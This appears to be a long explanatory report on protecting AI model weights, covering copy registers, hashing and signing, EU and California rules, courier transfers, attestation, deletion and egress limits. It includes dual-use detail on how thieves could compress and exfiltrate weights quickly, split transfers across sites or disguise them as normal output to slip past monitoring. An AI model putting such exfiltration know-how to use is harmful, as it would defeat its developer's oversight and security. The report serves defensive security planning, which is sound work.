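A model with one trillion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up 2 TB. Engineers might split it into 40 files of 50 GB, each with its own hash. To treat the set as one item, the register can hold a manifest, which lists the 40 hashes in order, and a hash of that manifest. Changing any file changes its hash and therefore the manifest's hash. If the engineers compress the model to half a byte per parameter, they need a new manifest with no visible relation to the old one.

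Hashes don't show how similar two files are. Someone who finds an unfamiliar file on a server can't tell from its hash whether it is a compressed copy of the company's best model or an abandoned experiment. The register therefore has to link each version to its parent and record how staff made one from the other. If the company learns that a thief has the original, it can follow the links to every version made from it and see where else the same abilities are stored.

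The developer must also decide how small a piece of the model deserves an entry. RAND recommends assuming that a thief would take only 4 bits of each parameter, because models still perform decently at that precision. It adds that in models made of many specialised parts, perhaps a quarter of the weights could provide dangerous capabilities. For the trillion-parameter model, that comes to

10¹² × 0.5 bytes × 0.25 = 125 GB

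or one-sixteenth of the original 2 TB. RAND gave this advice to help developers set limits on data leaving a protected system, but it applies equally to registers. A register of complete, full-precision copies would leave out files that are well worth stealing.

Encryption makes a second hash useful. The hash of the decrypted weights identifies the model, but anyone checking it needs the key. A cloud provider's staff can use the hash of the encrypted file to confirm that the file is intact without being able to read it. If the developer also encrypts each copy with a different key, each encrypted file has a different hash, which works much like a warhead's serial number. If the file turned up somewhere it shouldn't be, the developer could tell which registered copy it came from, unless a thief had decrypted the weights first.

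### What a signature proves

A developer can also sign a model by computing its hash and using a private key to produce a digital signature for that hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the private key's holder approved that exact file. In a separate list of security controls for AI, RAND recommends hashes and digital signatures for detecting unauthorised changes to weights. A serving machine that loads only files with a valid signature would reject a version an intruder had altered.

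A signature proves where a file came from and that it hasn't been altered, but it doesn't limit or count copies. A thief can copy the signature along with the file, and the stolen model will pass the same check as the original. A signature also doesn't show that the signer chose the right file. If an engineer signs the company's best model under the name of a small test model, the signature will be valid but the label will be wrong. Minot's crew chief also signed for missiles without checking them.

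Signing could still help keep the register complete. Every compressed or fine-tuned version needs a new signature before the serving machines will accept it, so the signing software could require a register entry first. This rule would not cover checkpoints or researchers' private copies, which don't need signatures because they aren't served to the public.

The same RAND list recommends a central inventory, but only of production models, meaning those already in regular use. It also recommends regular backups, partly to help prevent theft. Backups help a developer recover from damage, but each one is another copy that could be stolen, so the inventory should include them too.

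### A minimal entry

No public standard sets out the fields of a weight register in detail, so the entry below is an illustration. It describes a compressed copy of an imaginary model called Heron.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Copy number | C-044 | Tells this copy from identical ones |
| Model and version | Heron 3, compressed to 4 bits | Shows how sensitive the file is |
| Hashes | One for the weights, one for the encrypted file | Confirm what the file is and that it is intact |
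| Location | Provider A, Ohio data centre | Tells staff where to look |
| Device | Server 21 | Allows a check of one particular machine |
| Custodian | Head of the serving team | Names the person who answers for the copy |
| Key | K-0417 | Identifies the key that unlocks this copy |
| Parent copy | C-031, Heron 3 at full precision | Links the version to its source |
| Created | 3 March | Starts the copy's history |
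| Last verified | 1 August | Shows how old the evidence is |
| Deleted | Blank | Stays blank until someone confirms the deletion |

The key field holds a reference number, never the key itself. A list of every copy's location would already be valuable to a thief, and including the keys would make it much more valuable.

On 3 March, software writes the file to server 21, recomputes both hashes from the stored data and only then creates the entry. At the start of each month, it repeats the check on the encrypted file and updates the verification date. In June, the head of the serving team leaves the company, and her successor reviews the entries before accepting responsibility for them.

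In August the developer has to return one rented server, and chooses server 21 at a planning meeting. Two days later a manager finds that server 12 has a failing disk and decides to return that one instead. The team that erases disks receives the new plan and wipes server 12, but the team that returns equipment is still using a spreadsheet from the meeting and sends back server 21. Server 21 leaves with the weights still on it while the erased server stays in its rack, much as the armed pylon flew to Louisiana while the prepared one stayed at Minot. A count of servers would not reveal the mistake, because the expected number left.

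The register correctly showed C-044 as live throughout, because its entry had no deletion date. At Minot the tracking software was also right, but the controller didn't look at it. A developer can make the lookup hard to skip by having staff scan each machine on its way out and using software to block its release if the register still lists a copy on it. The scan has to read the machine itself, because someone who typed in the number from the new plan would clear server 12 and could still load server 21 onto the truck. Typing in the number from the spreadsheet would at least bring up the live entry for server 21.

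The result would be worse if staff recorded planned deletions as completed. If a clerk had marked C-044 as deleted after the first meeting, server 21 would have passed the scan for release, just as anyone who looked up the missile parts at Hill would have found them listed as batteries. Staff should therefore fill in the deletion field from a reading of the disk after the wipe.

If the server leaves anyway, the error could last a few weeks, until the September check shows that the server is missing. The developer can then destroy key K-0417, which makes the weights on the disk useless if no other copy of the key exists and nobody has already decrypted the file. Each copy of the weights needs its own key, because destroying a shared key would disable other copies still in use. The developer must also be able to reach the key. If the only copy of the key is in a security chip inside server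 21, it has left with the weights, and the developer has to trust the chip to protect it.

### The EU's registry measure

The most explicit rule on registers comes from the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to ensure their cyber and physical security but is vague about how. Following the Code is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company that does so complies with the Act, so the company doesn't have to prove compliance by other means.

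An appendix to the *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, sets out the security measures. Its first objective for protecting unreleased parameters is "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters across all devices and locations", to be met through a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores them. The appendix also calls for alerts when someone copies parameters to an unmanaged device, encryption in storage and transport, and regular inspections of data centres for unauthorised people or equipment.

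A signatory may do without a registry if it adopts another measure that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the substitute in the model report it sends to the EU's AI Office. For example, a developer might use technical controls that prevent weights from being stored outside a few fixed machines. It would still have to account for every copy on those machines, so the alternative would probably include some kind of list. Signatories may also introduce the measures in stages as a model becomes more capable.

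The Code doesn't specify what the registry must contain. It doesn't mention hashes, parent versions or custodians. It requires signatories to check at least every six months who and what may access the parameters, but it sets no interval for comparing the registry with the actual devices. Read literally, the listed measure calls for a list of devices and locations. Such a list could have a single line for a server holding five versions of a model, which would fall short of accountability for all copies.

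The glossary does not define "unreleased". The more natural reading is that parameters are unreleased as long as the public can't download them, because the Code requires the security measures to continue until the developer makes the parameters publicly available for download or securely deletes them. On this reading, a model that millions of people use through a website is still covered, and so are its old versions until someone deletes them.

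A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters are publicly available. This makes sense, because a thief could download the better one. But the developer's duty to track an old model may therefore end when someone else publishes a stronger one. A cautious developer would keep the entries anyway, since a model that is weaker overall might still be better at something dangerous.

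The glossary's definition of "model" also generally includes versions with few or no safety measures. The Code directs developers to give their evaluators access to such versions where appropriate, while taking account of the security risk. Evaluators can often work remotely on the developer's machines. If the developer sends them a copy instead, the register should show who has it and that it lacks the usual safeguards.

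The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the registry measure. Meta is not listed, and Kroet (2025) reported that it had refused to sign because, in its view, the Code restricts innovation. Meta must still meet the Act's security requirement, but not necessarily with a registry.

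Many of the smaller signatories may never need a register. The chapter applies only to models that pose systemic risk under the Act, and its drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would have them. They also warned that the Act's threshold, 10²⁵ operations of training computation, could soon cover hundreds of models unless the Commission changed it.

### California's duty to publish

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is binding but less specific about weights. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) applies its main duties to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including affiliated companies. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe, among other things, how they secure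 unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

The law doesn't mention a register, but a developer must comply with its own framework, so a published promise to track every copy becomes a legal duty. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework general, since one that describes only encryption and access controls makes no such promise. The developer may also redact details to protect its cybersecurity. Some secrecy is reasonable, because no developer should publish where its weights are stored, but the developer must explain the redaction as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years.

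California's SB 53 defines "model weight" but, like the EU's Code, leaves "unreleased" undefined. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to weights or their removal counts as a critical safety incident in its own right only if it results in death or injury, so a developer that discovered a theft that had caused neither might have nothing to report to the state. The Code, by contrast, counts the removal of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories must report within five days of learning that their model was involved.

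### Keeping fewer copies

A complete register makes copies easier to protect but doesn't reduce their number. RAND advises bringing all copies of the weights onto a limited number of systems with monitoring and controlled access. It calls this critical because many other protections depend on it.

At SL2, RAND accepts that researchers may make untracked copies. The developer must either prevent copies that break the storage rules or search its network regularly for them. At SL3, the weights must be kept in a small number of centrally managed locations, perhaps one each for training, research and public service, and employees can't create another at will. The machines holding the weights must not run less secure applications or serve other organisations, as cloud machines often do.

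One less secure copy can still undo all this, as RAND warns, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose that each of 12 well-guarded copies has a 1% chance of theft in a given year, and that the thefts are independent. The chance that a thief gets at least one is

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%

Now add one forgotten copy on a poorly protected server, with a 20% chance of theft:

1 − 0.99¹² × 0.80 ≈ 29%

Cutting the 12 guarded copies to two would reduce the first figure to about 2%, but the forgotten copy would keep the total risk at almost 22%. Even perfect protection for the guarded copies would leave a risk of 20%. The percentages are invented, and real copies are not independent, because one stolen password may open several of them. But the developer in this example would gain more from finding the forgotten copy than from any improvement to the others.

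The advice rests on interviews with about 30 experts rather than on measured theft rates. The experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2, which include central storage, and disagreed more about the higher levels. The advice is hard to check against actual thefts, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. (RAND counted leaks of models from Meta and Mistral, so the two reports appear to distinguish leaks from thefts.) The 2026 report also found that security varies across the industry and that some developers had made no public commitments about it.

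Centralising copies has drawbacks. A developer with one site loses its service if the site fails, and a company that buys computing from several clouds must put weights in each one to run its model on all of them. It can still limit the number of places that hold weights within each cloud and forbid copies elsewhere, which is closer to what RAND describes than a single vault would be.

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues goes further by confining systems with direct access to the most sensitive weights to isolated enclaves, each inside a single building. A developer may have several enclaves, but outgoing data is so strictly limited that staff would have to carry any large transfer on encrypted drives. According to the draft, this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. One speculative workaround is for the sites to train separately and exchange updates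 on physical drives once a day.

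## Moving weights between data centres and cloud providers

At least one AI company has already moved model weights by hand. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative with an armed escort carried the weights of o3, one of the company's reasoning models, into Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The weights were to be installed on a supercomputer called Venado. OpenAI had earlier announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to put o1 or a related model on the machine. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that o3 was running there on a classified network.

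Neither Vox nor the laboratory mentions whether OpenAI encrypted the files, who held the keys, or how anyone checked what was in the briefcases. Armed guards can stop a robbery but would not notice the wrong model in a briefcase. The six warheads mistakenly loaded at Minot also reached their destination safely. Catching that kind of error requires checking the contents at both departure and arrival, whether the weights travel by courier or over a network.

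### From request to deletion

The illustrative procedure below draws on measures from RAND and from the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues. In it, the developer of the imaginary model Heron 3 moves copy C-031, the full-precision version, from Provider A's data centre to Provider B's.

| Step | Nuclear counterpart | How Minot's error could recur |
|---|---|---|
| Request and two-person approval | Signed movement schedule | Both approvers read the same wrong request |
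| Identity check and encryption | Accountable officer reads the serial numbers and fills in Form 504 | Software takes the hash from the attached file instead of the register |
| Sending | Tow or flight | Staff choose the safeguards by the file's name |
| Receipt and hash check | New custodian reads the numbers and signs | Staff sign for the name on the package |
| Key release | Control centre looks up the load before it approves the tow | Staff release the key to a machine because a list calls it secure |
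| Register update on both sides | Each party keeps a copy of the custody form | Software records a planned arrival as a real one |
| Deletion of the source copy | None, because a weapon that leaves is gone from its shelter | A clerk marks the copy as deleted because the plan called for it |

The request names the copy, its hash in the register, the receiving device, and whether this is a move or an extra copy. RAND expects more than one person to authorise sensitive operations on weights from SL3 upwards. In the SL5 draft, at least one of the two approvers must have the highest of five internal clearance levels, and the system itself has to enforce the rule. One way to do so is to split the key that unlocks the source copy:

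K = A ⊕ B

K is the key, and A and B are the parts the two approvers hold. The symbol ⊕ means comparing two strings of bits and writing 1 wherever they differ and 0 wherever they match. If K is 1011 and A is a random 0110, then B is 1101. Someone who has only one part learns nothing about K, because every possible key is still equally likely. Real keys are much longer but are split the same way.

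Splitting the key requires two people to take part, but they may still make the same mistake. If both rely on the wording of the request, the second approval adds as little as a second signature on Minot's faulty schedule would have. It would be better for one person to compare the request with the register and the other to check the file.

Giving both jobs to AI agents provides weaker protection than giving them to two people, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on the views of more than 20 experts and officials. Agents trained on similar data are likely to have the same blind spots, and the same malicious input may deceive both. The agenda recommends human review, limits built into hardware, or formal proofs instead.

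After approval, software on a protected machine decrypts C-031, computes its hash and compares it with the hash in the request. It then encrypts the weights with a new key that no other copy uses, and hashes the encrypted file. RAND asks for at least 128-bit encryption at SL1. From SL2, it asks for 256-bit encryption in storage, with the keys in a dedicated management system.

The expected hash must come from the register. If the software instead computes it from the attached file and prints it on the delivery note, every later check will confirm that the file matches the note, even if an engineer attached the wrong model.

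The 2 TB file takes less than half an hour to send over a connection of 10 gigabits per second:

2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 1,600 seconds

A courier who carries the weights on a drive for five hours moves them at an average of about 0.9 gigabits per second, which is slower but good enough for an occasional move. The key never travels with the drive. The drive holds a copy of the weights, so it needs its own entry in the register until staff wipe it.

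On arrival, Provider B's staff compute the hash of the encrypted file from their own storage and compare it with a value the developer sent separately. A missile launch crew similarly compares a warhead's number with a form faxed separately. The hash check reveals damage or substitution, but the staff can't use it to identify the model. Because the file is encrypted, they must rely on its label, whereas at Minot anyone with a flashlight could look through the window in the missile.

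A provider that relies on labels to decide how carefully to guard files could therefore repeat the mistake made at Minot. It could instead treat every encrypted package from the developer as if it held the most capable model. Similarly, the Defense Science Board wanted a signed handover for any missile that could carry a warhead.

After the developer releases the key, the receiving machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and computes their hash again. It loads the weights only if this hash matches the one in the request, which is the equivalent of the flashlight check. The developer then opens a register entry for the new copy, C-052, and Provider B records the same number against the device that holds it.

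Staff should delete the source only after the new copy has passed this check and run successfully. Until then a move by courier adds two copies, one on the drive and one at the destination. If the register began with 12 copies, the sum is

12 + 1 (drive) + 1 (destination) − 1 (drive wiped) − 1 (source deleted) = 12

If nobody carries out the last deletion, the developer has made an extra copy instead of moving one, and the register should show 13.

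### What attestation proves about the receiving machine

Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a machine has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing is meant to protect them while they are decrypted. It runs the model in a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from the cloud provider's administrators.

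The developer can't see inside the provider's building, so it relies on attestation to find out whether such an environment is there. The SL5 draft describes the basic mechanism. The manufacturer builds a secret identity key into each chip. As the chip starts up, it records measurements of the software it loads and signs them with a protected key. The developer's key server can check the signature without trusting the machine around the chip.

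In a typical exchange, the server sends the chip a random number, which the chip includes in its signed report so that nobody can reuse an old report. The server confirms that the signature belongs to a genuine chip and that the measurements are on the developer's approved list. It then encrypts the weights' decryption key so that only that chip can open it.

This is a better safeguard than the lookup that Minot's controller skipped before he approved the tow, because the weights stay unreadable until the machine passes. But Gekker and colleagues point out that a firmware update can change the measurements, so a healthy machine may fail until the developer adds the new version to the approved list. Engineers with a stalled service would then have a reason to ask for an exception.

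A valid report identifies the chip and its software, but not the chip's location. If the provider moves a server to another building, the report may look the same, so the location field in the register still depends on the provider's records.

The report also can't show that the approved software is safe. An intruder who controls the rest of the machine might extract the weights by combining permitted operations that are each harmless alone. Thiergart and colleagues write that current chips have no mechanism to prevent this. They suggest having the chip accept only approved sequences of operations, or limiting it to larger blocks of code that developers have checked as a whole.

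According to RAND, skilled state attackers with physical access can extract data even from specialised security hardware. A cloud provider's staff, or someone who has infiltrated them, would have that access.

A thief who obtains the decryption key does not need to pass attestation. RAND's report gives the example of attackers who used one stolen cryptographic key to forge login credentials for Microsoft's Outlook and access the accounts of dozens of organisations. A developer that keeps its keys in the cloud provider's key system relies on one company to protect both the encrypted file and the key that opens it. The developer can avoid this by running its own key server, but it then has to secure the server and keep it working.

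### Gaps in current chips

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that confidential computing was the next strategic step for protecting weights, but RAND judged that it was not ready for production. Two years later, Gekker and colleagues describe major projects by Microsoft with OpenAI, and by Amazon with Anthropic, to use it for running models. They still see a substantial gap between demonstrations and working systems. Most of the effort has gone into running finished models, although training produces checkpoints that are just as sensitive.

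*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) reports that most models still run without this protection, partly because it slows responses by roughly 10 to 20%. Where a provider does use it, the chip controls access to its main memory but keeps the weights there unencrypted, since decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. Someone who gets around the access controls can therefore read the weights. A large model also runs on many chips at once, and one unprotected machine among them breaks the protection.

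The SL5 draft also points out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate memory and check code, so the developer has to trust that processor as well. It adds that manufacturers don't design their products to resist physical attacks. The draft asks for AI chips that control their own memory, encrypt data sent between them, and resist tampering wherever weights are unencrypted. It urges developers to approach manufacturers early, because such features take years to design.

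Attestation is harder for developers that use several clouds. Gekker and colleagues write that the industry has no common standard for it, so a key server has to interpret different kinds of reports from different manufacturers. Each kind needs its own approved list, which gives staff more chances to approve the wrong thing.

Jain and colleagues propose a partial remedy that works on existing chips. Their software scatters a model's weights around the chip's memory, so a thief who copies the memory gets fragments in an unknown order. It does not protect against an intruder who controls the serving software and can look up the order. They say the aim is to make theft harder, not to keep the weights secret.

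### Sealed modules for weights

Banks and other organisations often keep cryptographic keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a key internally without releasing it. In 2024, RAND recommended developing a similar device for AI models, and Gekker and colleagues describe one in more detail. Their secure weight module would store the weights and do all the computation inside a sealed boundary. Users could send it questions and receive answers, but it would have no command for reading out the weights.

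The difficulty is the size of the weights. A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes, while Heron 3's weights take up 2 TB, more than 60 billion times as much. A security module for keys can use a fairly simple chip, but a module for weights would need something close to a full AI processor inside the sealed case. The agenda cites estimates that making hardware resistant to the most capable states would take 18 months to 4 years, and puts the complete module several years away.

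Such modules would make weights much easier to count. If nobody could copy the weights out, each module would hold one copy, and a thief would have to take the module itself, which would leave a gap in the rack. The developer would still have to account for the file it used to load the modules, because that file could be copied like any other.

A thief could also imitate the model without touching the module, by collecting many of the model's answers and training another model on them. Gekker and colleagues call this an open problem for many uses. The experts they consulted ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the agenda's priorities and the module eighth.

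### Evidence of deletion

Once C-052 is running at Provider B, the developer wants Provider A's copy erased. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) is the current US guidance on wiping storage, and replaced a 2014 edition in September 2025. One of its methods is cryptographic erase, which means destroying the key to encrypted data, as with key K-0417 above.

Destroying the encryption key is quick and works even on a disk that the developer can't reach, but only if every copy of the key is destroyed, including backups. RAND recommends at SL5 that developers have no way to recover a lost key, which would make its destruction final. An accidental loss would also be final, so the developer would need another copy of the weights encrypted under a different key.

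When a developer holds its own key, the key is outside the device that stores the data. The new edition of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the US standards agency NIST, clarifies when such externally managed keys are potentially acceptable for cryptographic erase, allows more types of key, and adds guidance on wiping the keys themselves (NIST, 2025). The agency's bulletin on the guidelines adds that the revision addresses how to establish trust in a vendor's wiping methods and shifts the emphasis from decisions about individual disks to a programme for the whole organisation. A programme like this suits weights, because the hard part is often knowing which disks to wipe.

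Suppose Provider A sends the developer a certificate listing the serial numbers of the wiped drives, with a reading taken from each drive after the wipe. The developer adds its own record that it destroyed the key. This evidence covers only those drives and that key. If an administrator once saved the decrypted weights to another drive, that drive will not be on the certificate, and the copy will still be readable without the key.

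No check can prove that such a copy does not exist, because someone would have to search every device the provider owns and every device its staff might have sent the file to. Once all six warheads were at Barksdale, the Air Force could be sure that Minot had kept none of them, but Provider A may still have a copy of the weights after they arrive at Provider B.

The developer's best evidence comes from before the deletion. If its key server released the key only to machines that passed attestation, the provider's staff could have obtained readable weights only by defeating the hardware or finding a flaw in the approved software. The deletion certificate is much weaker evidence if an engineer once emailed the key to fix an urgent fault. A developer should therefore keep the history of key releases after removing the copy from the register.

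### What the developer and the provider can see

The developer remains responsible for its weights when another company stores them, just as an Air Force base can remain accountable for weapons stored in another base's shelter. The provider is responsible for the building, the machines and the people who enter. Jain and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the developer runs its own software on rented machines but the provider owns the servers and the connections between them. The developer can't audit everyone who has access to that equipment.

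RAND accepts this division at the lower levels. A developer that stores its weights with a standard cloud provider automatically meets the SL2 requirement for guarded data centres. At SL3 the developer has to arrange with the provider for dedicated machines for weights and frequent searches of the premises for intruders.

Contracts differ, but the division of work largely determines what each side can know without asking the other.

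| Fact about a copy | Developer | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| Which model it is | Knows from the register | Has only the label, if the file is encrypted |
| When someone released the key, and to which machine | Knows from its key server | May see that a machine started work |
| Which physical drive holds the file | Depends on the provider's records | Knows from its equipment records |
| Whether a failed drive has left the building | Depends on the provider's report | Knows from its disposal records |
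| Who has entered the server room | Depends on the provider's report | Knows from its entry logs |

Neither the developer nor the cloud provider can do a full reconciliation alone. The developer may have an accurate entry for copy C-052 but not know that the provider's technician has replaced the drive it is on, and the provider may track that drive without knowing that it holds anything unusual. A contract could require both companies to sign one record for each transfer, listing the copy number, the encrypted file's hash and the drive's serial number, and to compare these records regularly. This would not require the provider to show its other customers' data or the developer to reveal what the model can do.

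Confidential computing lets the provider see even less. Gekker and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the two companies can work together without revealing trade secrets to each other. But it also means that provider staff, who could otherwise warn that a file is in the wrong place, can't notice the error because they never learn what the file contains. At Minot, the maintenance supervisor objected to the tow because she knew what her own shop had worked on.

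OpenAI could probably see even less of what happened to its weights at Los Alamos. Vox describes the laboratory's computers as a closed system with no connection to the wider internet. A key server at OpenAI could not have exchanged messages with Venado in the usual way, so any attestation would have had to happen on site. OpenAI would also depend on the laboratory to learn what later happened to the weights.

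### Enclaves and couriers in the SL5 draft

The SL5 draft would make deliveries like the one to Los Alamos the normal way to move a complete model. The draft is version 0.1, from March 2026, and focuses on measures that take years to prepare. Its goal is for developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

The draft forbids direct network connections between its single-site enclaves. Each enclave connects to the developer's wider protected network, but the cap on outgoing data is too low for sending a complete model, so complete models are moved on encrypted drives. The draft calls for "appropriate physical safeguards" when moving the drives but doesn't specify them. The nuclear forces' signed handovers would be an obvious template.

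Only people with the highest internal clearance may enter the rooms at either end of the transfer unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. This protects against a lone insider copying weights to a drive, but less well against a shared mistake. At Minot, several members of the team went into the shelter together and still made one.

The wider protected network, outside the enclaves, may link several sites. Each link needs at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product does not expose the traffic. The checks at Minot were not independent of each other in this way.

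Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether even several such devices could protect a long-distance link between enclaves against the most capable states. If not, training across distant sites would have to rely on physical drives. The researchers invite security analysis of such links and ideas for training without them, and say that new evidence may change the requirements.

A rough calculation shows that delay is a bigger obstacle than volume. A courier who delivers 2 TB once a day provides an average of

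2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 185 million bits per second

which is comparable to a good home internet connection. But suppose that the sites would normally combine their results every 30 seconds. That makes 2,880 exchanges a day, and the courier replaces them with one. In between, each site would be training a slightly different model. The draft's speculative example of daily exchanges concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error. Sites can carry out many of the trials separately, so this kind of training may tolerate the delay better than others.

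Couriers would also add custody work. Two sites that each send the other a drive every day would make 180 deliveries in a 90-day training run. Each delivery would need a handover, a hash check, a register entry and a final wipe of the drive. The crews would soon find this work as routine as Minot's ferry flights.

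## Finding copies that the register does not show

A developer can search its own systems for stray copies and ask its providers to search theirs. No count can reveal copies that have left those systems, so the developer has to rely on monitoring outgoing data or on evidence that appears later.

### Searching storage for stray copies

The search has to cover devices that are not in the register. Invoices are a good place to start, because somebody is still paying for a forgotten test server even if it is missing from the register.

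Software can then compute a hash for each file it finds and compare it with the hashes in the register. This takes a long time if it has to read everything. Suppose that a company has 10,000 TB of storage and the software reads 10 GB per second:

10¹⁶ bytes ÷ 10¹⁰ bytes per second = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 12 days

A weekly search would have to skip small files, but engineers often split a model into pieces, so the size cut-off has to be low enough to include them. A search that ignored everything under 100 GB would miss all forty 50 GB files in the earlier example. A cut-off of 1 GB would catch them and still skip most documents and source code.

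Hashes find only exact copies, so the software also needs a way to recognise altered ones. A model file normally lists the model's layers and their dimensions, and a compressed version usually keeps them. If an unfamiliar file's layers and dimensions match Heron 3's, the software can compare a sample of the weights in the two files. A close match would suggest that someone made the unfamiliar file by compressing Heron 3 or training it further.

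Encryption defeats this comparison, because an encrypted model looks like random data. The software can only flag a large encrypted file that has no register entry, and someone then has to ask its owner what it is. An employee who wanted to hide a copy could encrypt it and give it an ordinary name, so the search works best for finding copies left by mistake, such as old checkpoints and temporary files.

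A cloud provider has to search its own systems, since the developer usually can't. If the developer supplies the hash of the encrypted file, the provider can find exact copies, including any that its backup software made automatically. To find decrypted copies, the provider would also need the hash of the decrypted weights. It could learn nothing useful about the weights themselves from that hash, but it could use the hash to recognise the model, which a secretive developer might not want.

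When a search finds a stray copy, deleting it immediately would correct the count but could destroy evidence. Staff should first work out how long the copy has been there and who could have read it, and then decide, as the US Navy does with keys, whether to presume a theft.

Preventing stray copies takes less work than finding them. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic lists ten notable security controls for its weights, one of which uses the cloud platforms' rules to block anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter. None of the ten is a regular search for stray copies, though the company may carry out searches without listing them. A company that uses such a block still needs to search, because the block doesn't remove copies made before it was in place or stray copies inside the perimeter.

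### How long a model takes to leave

An egress limit is a cap on how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. A 1 TB model is 8 × 10¹² bits, so over a connection of 1 gigabit per second it leaves in

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds

or about 2.2 hours. If nobody watched that connection for 36 hours, roughly the time the Minot warheads went unnoticed, about 16 TB could leave. At 1 megabit per second, the model would take about 93 days, and only 16 GB could leave in 36 hours.

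The 93-day estimate is for a thief who sends the model at full size. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) report that a thief could first compress a model 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality. This would cut the transfer time to between about six days and 22 hours.

| Egress limit | Full 1 TB model | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
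|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 83 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 5.8 days | 22 hours |
| 10 kilobits per second | 25 years | 19 months | 93 days |

The evidence for 16-fold compression is stronger than the evidence for 100-fold. The researchers measured 16-fold compression on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, whose score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. A model with 7 billion parameters fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at roughly tenfold compression, although the researchers put much less effort into restoring its score. For the highest ratios, they checked only how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals in a model with 70 billion parameters, and did not run full evaluations. Larger models seemed easier to compress, which is a concern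 because the models that developers most want to protect are much larger than these. A cautious developer would plan for 16-fold compression and treat 100-fold as possible.

These ratios assume an original with two bytes per parameter. Many models are already stored more compactly, so they have less room to shrink. It is safer for a developer to start from the number of parameters than from the size of the file. The small model still worked well at 1.15 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with one trillion parameters comes to about 144 GB, which takes 13 days to leave at 1 megabit per second. If the developer wants a theft to take at least 90 days, the limit has to be

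1.15 × 10¹² bits ÷ (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 150,000 bits per second

RAND earlier advised assuming 4 bits per parameter. For the same 90 days, that assumption would give a limit about three and a half times as high, so a developer that followed the advice in 2024 may need to revise its figure.

The limit also has to apply to all exits combined. Suppose a thief can reach identical copies at five sites, each with its own limit of 1 megabit per second. The thief could take a different fifth of the file from each site and get the uncompressed model out in 19 days instead of 93.

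### A slow theft still has to be noticed

An egress limit gives the defenders time, which is useful only if they are likely to notice the theft. Suppose that monitoring has a 1% chance of catching it on any given day. The chance of catching it before the whole model has left is

1 − 0.99⁹³ ≈ 61%

for the full 1 TB file at 1 megabit per second, but only

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 6%

if the thief compresses it 16 times. To get back to 61%, the developer would have to raise the daily chance to about 14%, or lower the limit. Brown and colleagues assume a daily chance of just 0.1%, because a careful attacker would try to stay inconspicuous. At that rate, even the 93-day theft has a 91% chance of success.

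Machines that serve a model do one job and send answers in a consistent format, so their traffic should be fairly easy to monitor. But according to the paper, the load varies a lot from one moment to the next, which could hide a thief's activity. A thief could also disguise stolen data as ordinary answers, so checking the format isn't enough.

Monitoring can also fail for much longer than 36 hours. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's second risk report, Anthropic's filters against biological misuse were off for traffic from its human feedback vendors from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log of what they would have flagged. These filters screened what people asked the model and did not check for weights leaving. But if an egress monitor failed in the same way for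 eleven months, about 3.6 TB could leave unnoticed even at 1 megabit per second.

### The outgoing data that users need

A limit of 1 megabit per second allows 86.4 billion bits to leave each day. Whether that is enough depends on what the system is for. Brown and colleagues estimate that a person who reads ten pages of a model's text a day receives about 240,000 bits, so the limit could serve 360,000 people. If each also wanted one image a day, it could serve about 7,000. If each also wanted half an hour of voice and half an hour of video a day, it could serve nine.

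In the paper's example, a large public service has 100 million daily users, whose text alone comes to 3 TB a day. That is more than the size of many models. An egress limit high enough for this service can't by itself make the theft of a 1 TB file slow.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues applies its bandwidth cap in a more favourable setting, because its enclaves serve development, training and internal use, and the wider network around them has no connection to outside networks. The draft calls for a physical cap at each enclave's boundary, which should prevent the theft of weights "even if other security measures fail". Slow hardware still limits the transfer rate when an intruder takes over a server and changes the limits set in its software.

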